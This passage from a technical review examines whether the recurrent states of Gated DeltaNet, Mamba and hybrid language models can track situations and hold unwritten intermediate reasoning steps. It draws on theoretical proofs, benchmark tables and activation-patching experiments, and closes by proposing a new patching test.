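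Grazzi, Siems and colleagues proved the general version in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2025). According to Steifer's summary in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), no finite-precision linear recurrent network can solve parity if its transitions have only positive eigenvalues. Letting β range up to 2 removes this obstacle.

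Some tasks need more than one reflection per token. Counting modulo three requires a transition that returns the state to its starting point after three steps, such as a rotation by 120 degrees. The matrix I − 2kkᵀ is a reflection, and two reflections across lines 60 degrees apart produce that rotation. DeltaProduct (Siems et al., 2025) performs several delta-rule steps for each token, so it can multiply reflections. Grazzi and colleagues showed that products of such matrices are enough for any regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a finite number of internal states can recognise.

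An earlier result covers layers without the delta rule. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) showed that models whose transition matrix is diagonal or the same at every token, including Mamba, can't track arbitrarily many rearrangements of five items, assuming a widely believed conjecture in circuit complexity. Mamba-2 and GLA also have diagonal transitions. Gated DeltaNet's transitions are neither diagonal nor fixed, so the result doesn't apply to it.

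All these proofs concern texts of unlimited length. A layer with λ = 1 can still count to 60 exactly, and the feedforward network above it can learn which of those counts are odd. The proofs therefore don't show that a model must fail at a reasoning problem with only three or four steps. They do suggest that a model that solves short problems may have learned a method that fails on longer ones.

### Errors that the state cannot correct

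Even a layer with suitable eigenvalues has trouble over long texts, because small errors accumulate in its state. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove that no affine update (a linear map plus a constant) can both track a situation exactly and correct errors that push the state towards a different situation. Every layer in the gated linear-attention family uses an affine update.

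The proof is short. Let the vector c₁ represent "Ana has the red key" and c₂ represent "Ana has the blue key". Two swaps in a row leave everything as it was, so their combined update, h → Ah + b, must return each vector to itself:

A c₁ + b = c₁,  A c₂ + b = c₂

Subtracting one equation from the other gives A(c₁ − c₂) = c₁ − c₂, so the update preserves both the difference between the two situations and any error in that direction. If the state has drifted a tenth of the way from c₁ to c₂, it is still a tenth of the way there after the two swaps. A forget gate below 1 would shrink the error and the difference between the situations by the same factor. A nonlinear update can pull the state back towards whichever situation is nearer, because its effect can depend on where the state is.

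If every step adds an error of 1 percent of the distance between the situations, always in the same direction, the state reaches the halfway point after 50 steps. Errors in varying directions partly cancel, so the state would take more steps to get there.

Chung and colleagues trained small models on sequences of up to 60 tokens and tested them on up to 1,000. The tasks included parity, counting modulo six, and tracking the order of three items through a series of rearrangements. The table gives the longest tested sequence on which each model stayed at or above 90 percent accuracy, first with one layer and then with two. A dash means the model didn't learn the task at the training lengths.

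| Model | Parity | Counting modulo six | Order of three items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Recurrent network with gates set by the input alone | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| Classical recurrent network (tanh) | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

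Only the last model in the table has a nonlinear update, and it never failed. Gated DeltaNet's success on parity suggests that this version allowed negative eigenvalues, since a version with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 would be unlikely to get that far. Parity is also a weak test of error correction, as Chung and colleagues point out. Each 1 in the input flips the sign of both the state and its error, so the error stays the same size, and the answer remains correct as long as the error is small.

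The gated network in the fifth row is affine but still tracked three items for 1,000 tokens, so the theorem doesn't predict the length at which a model will fail. Accumulated error is a better predictor. Chung and colleagues measured it as the spread among states representing the same situation, relative to the distance between states representing different situations. On the three-item task, the point at which this ratio passed one half correlated with the length at which affine models failed (r = 0.87, both on a logarithmic scale). The scores are the best across several settings and three random seeds, so a typical training run would do worse.

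A language model also has nonlinear feedforward networks between its recurrent layers, and these can remove noise from what is read out of a state. But the cleaned-up result goes to the layers above and can't return to the state it came from, so the lower layer keeps drifting. Writing a step out as text corrects the error if the model picks the right word, because the first layer then receives the exact embedding of that word instead of the noisy vector that produced it.

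### What a hybrid can do without writing

Steifer proves that combining recurrence with attention can remove the need to write steps out. In the task, the model reads a string of n bits followed by a position, and must answer "yes" if the bit at that position differs from the parity of the whole string. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1 and position 2, the parity is 1 because there are three ones, and the second bit is 0, so the answer is "yes".

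A hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers above it can answer at once. The recurrent layer tracks the parity as the bits arrive. The first attention layer then finds the requested position, and the second fetches the bit. The parity appears nowhere in the text, but higher layers use it in the answer. S can therefore, in principle, hold an intermediate result that the model needs but has not written out.

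Each pure design has a different difficulty.

- A pure attention model with a fixed number of layers can't compute parity for long strings in one pass. It has to write a number of intermediate tokens that grows as a power of the length of the input.
- A pure Gated DeltaNet doesn't know which bit it will need until it has read them all. Its state must therefore hold at least n − 1 bits, and if the state is too small, no amount of writing afterwards can recover what it lost. (The bound is n − 1 because, when n is odd, flipping every bit in the string leaves all the answers unchanged.)

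The results assume that the model stores each number with fixed precision. The Gated DeltaNet layer in the construction keeps α and β between 0 and 1, and avoids the limit on parity by reading each bit as two tokens. In exact arithmetic, two such updates couldn't swap a pair of states, since a swap requires an eigenvalue of −1, so the construction presumably relies on rounding.

The proof concerns how the required storage grows with string length, and it rules out little at practical sizes. For the pure 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet described earlier, the storage bound would exclude only strings longer than about 400 million bits. Also, even if suitable weights exist, ordinary training may not find them.

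### A transformer and a hybrid on the same problems

In *Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs*, Rawat, Flek and colleagues (2026) compared trained models on problems that need both tracking and recall. They used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 transformer and a closely matched hybrid in which Gated DeltaNet layers replace most of the attention layers. The "Instruct" version of each model could use at most 40 tokens for its answer, and the "Think" version could write up to 6,000 tokens, including its reasoning.

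One task gave the model a table of planets and variables that pointed to its rows. After a series of swaps between the variables, the model had to identify which of two planets a variable now pointed to. Without written reasoning, the hybrid did better than the transformer on easy and moderately difficult versions, but the accuracy of both fell towards chance as the table and the number of swaps grew. The Think versions of both models did much better at those difficulties.

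The other task described particles of equal mass that exchange velocities when they collide. The model had to choose a particle's final velocity from four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. Without written reasoning, both models scored between 27 and 40 percent at every difficulty, even with only four particles and four collisions. With written reasoning, both were nearly perfect on short problems. At 32 particles and 32 collisions, the transformer scored 49 percent and the hybrid 93. At 64 of each, with unreadable answers counted as wrong, the transformer scored 3 percent and the hybrid 45.

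Written reasoning therefore made the larger difference, and the hybrid's advantage was greatest on long problems that the model worked through in writing. That advantage is weak evidence that its recurrent states tracked the particles better. At the highest difficulty, 97 percent of the hybrid's readable answers were correct, so nearly all its errors were failures to produce a readable answer. The gap between the models may partly reflect how reliably each one finishes a long piece of reasoning. Their later training may also differ, since the names of the hybrid versions include "SFT" (supervised fine-tuning) and those of the transformers don't. Rawat and colleagues call the findings suggestive.

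The direct answers are more relevant to unwritten reasoning because the model has to do the tracking internally. The hybrid's lead on the easier planet problems could mean that its recurrent layers carry updated information forward, but it could also come from better recall of the table. The hybrid had no clear advantage on the collision problems, even though a suitable recurrent layer could in principle perform each exchange of velocities with a single update.

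## Do the states of language models hold intermediate reasoning steps?

Three searches of the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2026 found no study that locates an unwritten reasoning step in the recurrent state of a gated linear-attention language model and then changes only that step to show that the model uses it. The search terms covered the method, Gated DeltaNet and Qwen3.5, and multi-step questions in Mamba, but did not name Kimi Delta Attention or RWKV-7. Such a study may exist that these terms missed or that was published only outside arXiv.

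Wang and Reid's work on Mamba-2, described earlier, comes closest to showing that recurrent states hold intermediate reasoning steps. However, some of the unstated concepts they recovered may have been present through association rather than reasoning, and their edits rarely produced the expected answer. The other relevant experiments either transplant recurrent states that carry information given in the prompt, or look for unwritten steps in models with a different kind of memory.

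### Recurrent states that redirect a lookup

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied how hybrid models retrieve a value from a list. In each prompt, they gave eight pairs, such as cherry=steel and mango=wood, and asked for the value of one key. They also supplied the start of the answer, "The value of mango is", so the next token had to be the value. Their main model was Qwen3.5-9B, which has eight blocks, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by a softmax-attention layer. It answered at least 99 percent of these prompts correctly.

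To find where the lookup happens, they cut the model off after each layer in turn and had the layers they kept choose among the eight values. Accuracy was no better than chance until they kept layer 19 (counting from zero), an attention layer they call the reader. It then jumped two-thirds of the way from chance to the full model's accuracy.

Zeng and colleagues next switched off the recurrent layers one block at a time, leaving the attention and feedforward layers in place. Without the first block, accuracy fell to 1 percent. Replacing that block with a fixed linear map, applied to each token separately, restored accuracy to 100 percent but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. The map has no memory, so this task doesn't depend on anything the first block keeps in its recurrent states. They call it the Encode block because it preserves the identity of each token for the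 layers above.

The block just before the reader, layers 16 to 18, has a different role. Removing it reduced the reader's attention on the correct entry from 83 to 6 percent, but accuracy stayed at 100 percent because later attention layers recovered the answer. The logit gap between the correct value and a wrong one fell from 23.8 to 11.6.

Zeng and colleagues took pairs of prompts with the same list but different questions, and copied this block's output at the final token from one prompt into the other. In 99 percent of pairs, the model then answered the question from the prompt that supplied the output. Copying the output of any other recurrent block never changed the answer. The researchers named layers 16 to 18 the Address block.

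They then ran both prompts up to the next-to-last token, copied the recurrent states of the three Address layers from one run to the other, and let the receiving run process its own final token. This redirected the answer in 99 percent of pairs. Copying the states of the first block, or of the block just below the Address block, had no effect. Giving the Address block the other prompt's input at the final token, without changing its states, also had no effect. The information that selects the entry therefore reaches the Address block through its memory of earlier tokens.

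The reader uses that information to form its query. Zeng and colleagues recomputed the reader's attention with either its query or its keys taken from a run without the Address block. The correct entry received the most attention in only about half the prompts when the query was replaced, but in all of them when the keys were replaced. The recurrent layers thus supply the address, and the attention layer uses it to find the value in its own cache.

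### A pointer to something the prompt states

This is strong evidence that a recurrent state can control a later answer, but the state here carries the key that the question asks about. The model doesn't have to infer that key, because the question names it and the supplied start of the answer repeats it.

The matched prompts make the result easier to interpret than most whole-state transplants, because the two prompts differ only in the key. They don't quite show whether the state holds the key or its value. Both prompts have the same list, so the answer would be the same whether the state holds the key "mango" or already holds the value "wood". Two findings favour the key. The model can't choose the right value when cut off below the reader, and transplanting the block's output moves the reader's attention to the other entry. Transplanting the state between prompts that pair the same keys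 with different values would test this directly. If the state holds the key, the model should give the value paired with that key in the receiving prompt.

Some of the effect may also have come through Gated DeltaNet's short convolution rather than through S. The key appears only a few tokens before the end, close enough for the convolution to reach it. This could have happened if the copied material, which Zeng and colleagues describe as recurrent states, also included the inputs that the convolution stores. Putting more text between the key and the final token would rule this out.

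How the signal is spread over layers matters for any search for reasoning links. In the two Qwen models examined layer by layer, copying the output of a single Address layer never changed the answer, but copying all three almost always did. In Granite4.0-1B, copying one layer's output was enough to change the answer in 93 percent of pairs. A researcher who edits one layer's state and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't use the information.

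### Other architectures and larger models

Granite4.0-1B, a Mamba-2 model, can use an address computed by Qwen3.5-0.8B, a Gated DeltaNet model. Zeng and colleagues fitted linear maps between the two models' internal vectors without changing either model's weights. Copying Qwen's Address output into Granite redirected 98 percent of answers, and copying in the other direction redirected 91 percent.

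They also replaced Granite's Address block with Qwen's whole block, so Qwen's block itself processed Granite's sequence. Accuracy was 92 percent, compared with 1 percent with the block missing and 28 percent with the recurrent layers in Qwen's block silenced. Results for the larger models were mixed. Qwen3.5-9B's block raised Granite4.0-7B's accuracy from 0 to 94 percent. The reverse swap used a version of Qwen3.5-9B cut off after the reader. Granite's blocks raised its accuracy only from 35 to 46 percent, compared with 75 percent with its own block.

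These results suggest that the two designs learned to compute similar addresses. They don't show whether the designs store those addresses in the same form, because Zeng and colleagues moved outputs and whole blocks between architectures, not the entries of S.

The arrangement changes as the models get larger. The table gives results for six Qwen3.5 models, averaged over three prompt wordings. The last model is a mixture of experts, which uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token.

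| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy without them | Answers redirected by transplanting their outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 6% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 41% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 94% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 92% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 | 34% | 75% |

In the two largest models, no single block can redirect the answer, because different blocks guide different readers. Removing all five Address blocks from the 27-billion-parameter model doesn't hurt its performance on this task, even though transplanting their outputs changes nearly every answer. Zeng and colleagues explain the same pattern in the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models by a weaker copy of the signal in later blocks, which takes over only when the main copy is missing. Deleting one copy of an intermediate result could likewise make the result seem unused, as it did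 in Jiang's parity experiments.

### A result that is not in the input

In the shell game, a ball goes under one of three identical cups, the cups change places several times, and the model has to give the ball's final position. No part of the input shows that position, so the model has to keep track of the ball through the swaps. In *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to answer with a single token, so it couldn't write down the position after each swap. This model has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and eight attention layers, and accepts both video and text.

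They also rebuilt the attention layers. After every short group of frames, each rebuilt layer recomputes the keys and values in its cache from its own output instead of its input. The layer can therefore use its result from one swap when it processes the next, which avoids the layer-order limit described in the previous section. They trained the model to give the ball's position after every group. On games of 50 swaps, longer than any in training, the rebuilt model was right 99 percent of the time. The same model fine-tuned without the rebuilt layers was right 38 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

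Ye and colleagues copied part of the model's memory from one game into the middle of another, then counted how many later answers switched to match the first game.

| Part of the memory copied | Later answers that switched |
|---|---|
| Attention cache | 98% |
| Attention cache for the latest group of frames only | 83% |
| States of all Gated DeltaNet layers | None |

The two transplants happened at different moments, which could explain why this result seems to contradict the one from the Address block. Zeng and colleagues copied the states just before the final token, so the model had almost no chance to overwrite them. Ye and colleagues copied them in the middle of a game. At the next group of frames, the attention layers still read the original ball position from their cache and passed it to the recurrent layers above, so a position copied into S could have disappeared within one swap.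 Ye and colleagues' experiment is therefore good evidence that this model relies on its attention cache to carry the position forward, but only weak evidence about what its recurrent states contain.

It also can't show where an unmodified Qwen3.5 would keep the position, because the rebuilding gave the attention layers an ability they normally lack. The fine-tuned model without rebuilt attention is more relevant. Ye and colleagues trained linear probes on its layers' outputs to find the ball's position after each swap. With every two additional swaps, the position first became readable about one attention layer higher, and after about ten swaps the probes couldn't find it in any layer.

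The position became readable at increasing depth, which suggests that the model combined each swap with the previous result in a higher layer. If a Gated DeltaNet layer had updated the position in its own state, the position should have stayed readable at the same depth. This interpretation fits the standard layer's inability to swap two stored items, described in the previous section.

Allowing negative eigenvalues removed this restriction, but the model still couldn't solve long games reliably. Accuracy rose from 91.6 to 98.8 percent on games of ten swaps, and from 38 to 49 percent on games of 50 swaps. On cup videos with 16 swaps, accuracy was 30 percent, no better than guessing. The model had learned its original weights under the restriction, and fine-tuning trained only small additions to them. A model trained with negative eigenvalues from the start might make better use of them.

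None of these probes reads the recurrent state S itself. The missing experiment is to transplant the Gated DeltaNet states in the ordinary fine-tuned model, using games short enough for that model to solve.

### When the model waits for the question

A derived result may also be missing from S because the model hasn't worked it out yet. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) studies language models that read a description of what several boxes contain, then a swap, then a question. It uses patching, which means transplanting activations between runs. Patching the full stop after the swap sentence mainly affected the box that the text referred to. It should have changed the answers about every box if the models had updated their record of all the boxes as soon as they read about the swap. Patching the colon just before the answer had a stronger and more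 consistent effect on all the boxes. The models had some information about the swap before the question, but they worked out most of its consequences only when they had to answer.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen3.5-9B. The experiment used 119 pairs of command histories, and one history in each pair was a "locked" version. The same histories were followed by either a question about the current state or a prompt for the model's next command. Activations from the locked run were patched into the other run at one of three places: the token that differed between the two histories, the rest of the history, or the question.

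For the question about the state, patching the rest of the history recovered at most 6 percent of the effect in the middle layers, while patching the question's tokens recovered up to 75 percent. For the next command, patching the rest of the history recovered 36 to 39 percent. The model therefore seems to compute an explicit description of the state mostly while processing the question, but to compute some of what it needs for an action earlier.

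Both experiments patched the vectors at particular tokens and did not determine what the recurrent states held. But they support putting the question before the facts, as in the two-fact test described earlier. If the question comes after the facts, S may not yet contain the conclusion when a researcher saves it.

Tracing an answer back through the recurrent memory doesn't solve this problem. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability of a fixed response under the original prompt with its probability when some prompt tokens are masked. It then divides the difference among those tokens, following their effects through the reads, writes and gates of each Gated DeltaNet layer and through attention. The contributions add up to the whole difference, and a negative contribution means the token made the response less probable.

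On Qwen3.5-9B, this method did better than an earlier one in deletion tests on most of 13 tasks. But it can score only tokens in the input. For the Taj Mahal question, it might show that "Taj Mahal" and "capital" both supported "New Delhi", but not whether the model represented India as an intermediate step, because "India" isn't in the question.

### Intermediate entities in transformers

Researchers have come closer to a complete test in transformers. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented facts, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The models then had to answer questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" in a single token. The harder questions chained four relations. Each question named the first person and the relations, but not the people in between.

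Linear probes recovered every intermediate person in a four-step chain from the vector at the last token of the question. Probes at other tokens did poorly. The researchers then replaced that vector, one layer at a time, with the vector from another question in which only one person in the chain was different. Changing the first intermediate person lowered the probability of the correct answer most when the vector was replaced in the first layer. Changing the second lowered it mainly in the second and third layers, and later people mattered in higher layers. So the model relied on the intermediate people, though it never wrote them out, and derived them in order as the vector passed up through the layers.

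With 500 people and 20 relations, about 20,000 training questions were enough for a language model to learn two-step chains, but four-step chains needed a hundred times as many. Training on shorter chains first reduced the four-step requirement to about 100,000 questions. A recurrent model with too little of this training may have no intermediate result to store.

The whole chain ran at one token, which is an even larger obstacle to applying this experiment to S. A recurrent model could answer the same questions in the same way without depending on any copy of the results in its states.

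Pretrained models may not follow such a neat sequence. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions about real facts that take up to four steps. They copied a vector from the model's run on a question into a separate prompt and looked at which entities the model then named. For four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer first became decodable from the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate entity became decodable from the token naming the subject, at layer 5.6.

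A model that strictly derived each entity from the one before should show the opposite order. Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall a range of related facts, including possible answers, and that later attention layers select among them. They acknowledge that readings from early layers are noisy, and the difference is little more than one layer. They also found no inversion on two-step questions. Still, finding both India and New Delhi inside a model would not by itself show that the model derived one from the other.

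### A closer test in looped transformers

*When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) examines whether looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, use the entities they retrieve on the way to an answer. The models learned a set of facts during training. Each question gave a starting entity and a series of relations, and training rewarded only the final answer.

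As the number of loops increased, linear probes found the intermediate entities in the order of the chain. To test whether the model used these entities, Massoli and colleagues took two ten-step questions with different starting entities but the same remaining relations. They found the latest intermediate entity that the probes could identify with confidence, and the token where the model represented it. They then replaced only the part of that token's vector that distinguished one entity from another, and let the model continue.

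When they did this at any of loops two to five, the model gave the answer that followed from the new entity in 79 to 97 percent of cases. Replacing an equally large part of the vector in random directions produced that answer 67 to 82 percentage points less often. In most cases, the probes also found the next two entities of the new chain after one more loop. The final answer appeared only later, so the edit hadn't simply inserted it.

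Massoli and colleagues also tested whether the edit had carried over some trace of the original question. They made the same replacement using a second question that reached the same intermediate entity through different relations, and the original answer survived in more than 99.5 percent of cases. The answer therefore depended on the entity and not on how the model had reached it. This result comes from one released model on artificial facts, but it is much better evidence that a model uses an intermediate reasoning step than anything yet available for S.

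### Swapping a link in the chain

Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, instead put the facts in the prompt, as statements of the form "A is B". The model had to decide which of two candidates it could reach from a starting item by following the statements. They trained several versions of a four-layer transformer. One version fed its final vector back in as its next input for six steps, without producing any words. It then had to answer from those six vectors alone, without access to the prompt.

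The researchers made a second version of each problem by swapping the endpoints of two statements at the same depth, one on the correct chain and one on a wrong chain. This reversed the correct answer but left the items and the order of the statements unchanged. They then took the vector from one of the six steps in the altered problem, put it into the original run, and recomputed the later steps.

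Transplanting an early vector could reverse the answer when the altered statement was near the start of the chain, but changes further along required later vectors. This suggests that the vectors held the model's progress along the chain, because a vector that held only a copy of the altered statement could have worked at an early step wherever the statement came in the chain. The largest effect came from a change at the fourth link of an eight-link chain, which raised the share of reversed answers by about 70 percentage points.

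The pattern was less clear in a version that could attend to the prompt while answering, and absent in one that received six blank "pause" tokens instead of its own vectors. A model that can attend to the prompt can rely less on stored conclusions. The same may apply to hybrid models, so stored reasoning steps may be easier to find in a purely recurrent model.

### Applying these tests to S

The control that reaches the same entity by a different route could carry over almost unchanged. Suppose a researcher has found the part of the state that stores "India" after the model reads about the Taj Mahal. Replacing that part with the corresponding part of a state from a question about the Ganges should leave the answer as "New Delhi". If the answer changes, the edit must have transferred something besides the country.

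The swapped chain needs more adaptation. Cheng and Zhang could transplant the model's progress separately from the prompt because the prompt remained in an attention cache. S is a single matrix that holds both the stated facts and anything derived from them, so transplanting all of S would also transplant the altered fact.

Since the update is linear in S, a researcher can separate what a layer wrote before the question from what it wrote afterwards. If S_q is the state just before the question, the state at the end of the question is

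S_end = S_q P + W

where P combines all the forgetting and erasing during the question, and W combines the writes made during it.

This separation would allow a small change to the experiment by Zeng and colleagues. The prompt could keep their list of values and add, "Lina bought the mango. Omar bought the cherry." The researcher would ask for the value of the fruit Lina bought and supply a start to the answer that does not name the fruit. A second prompt would swap the two purchases and keep the same question. The researcher would then replace W in the Address layers of the second prompt with W from the first, just before the final token, and leave S_q and P unchanged.

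If those writes contain only "Lina", the model should still find in the second prompt that she bought the cherry, and answer "steel". If they contain the result that the fruit being asked about is the mango, the answer should change to "wood". The mango is not in the question, so that change would be evidence that the layers had stored a derived link and that the model used it.
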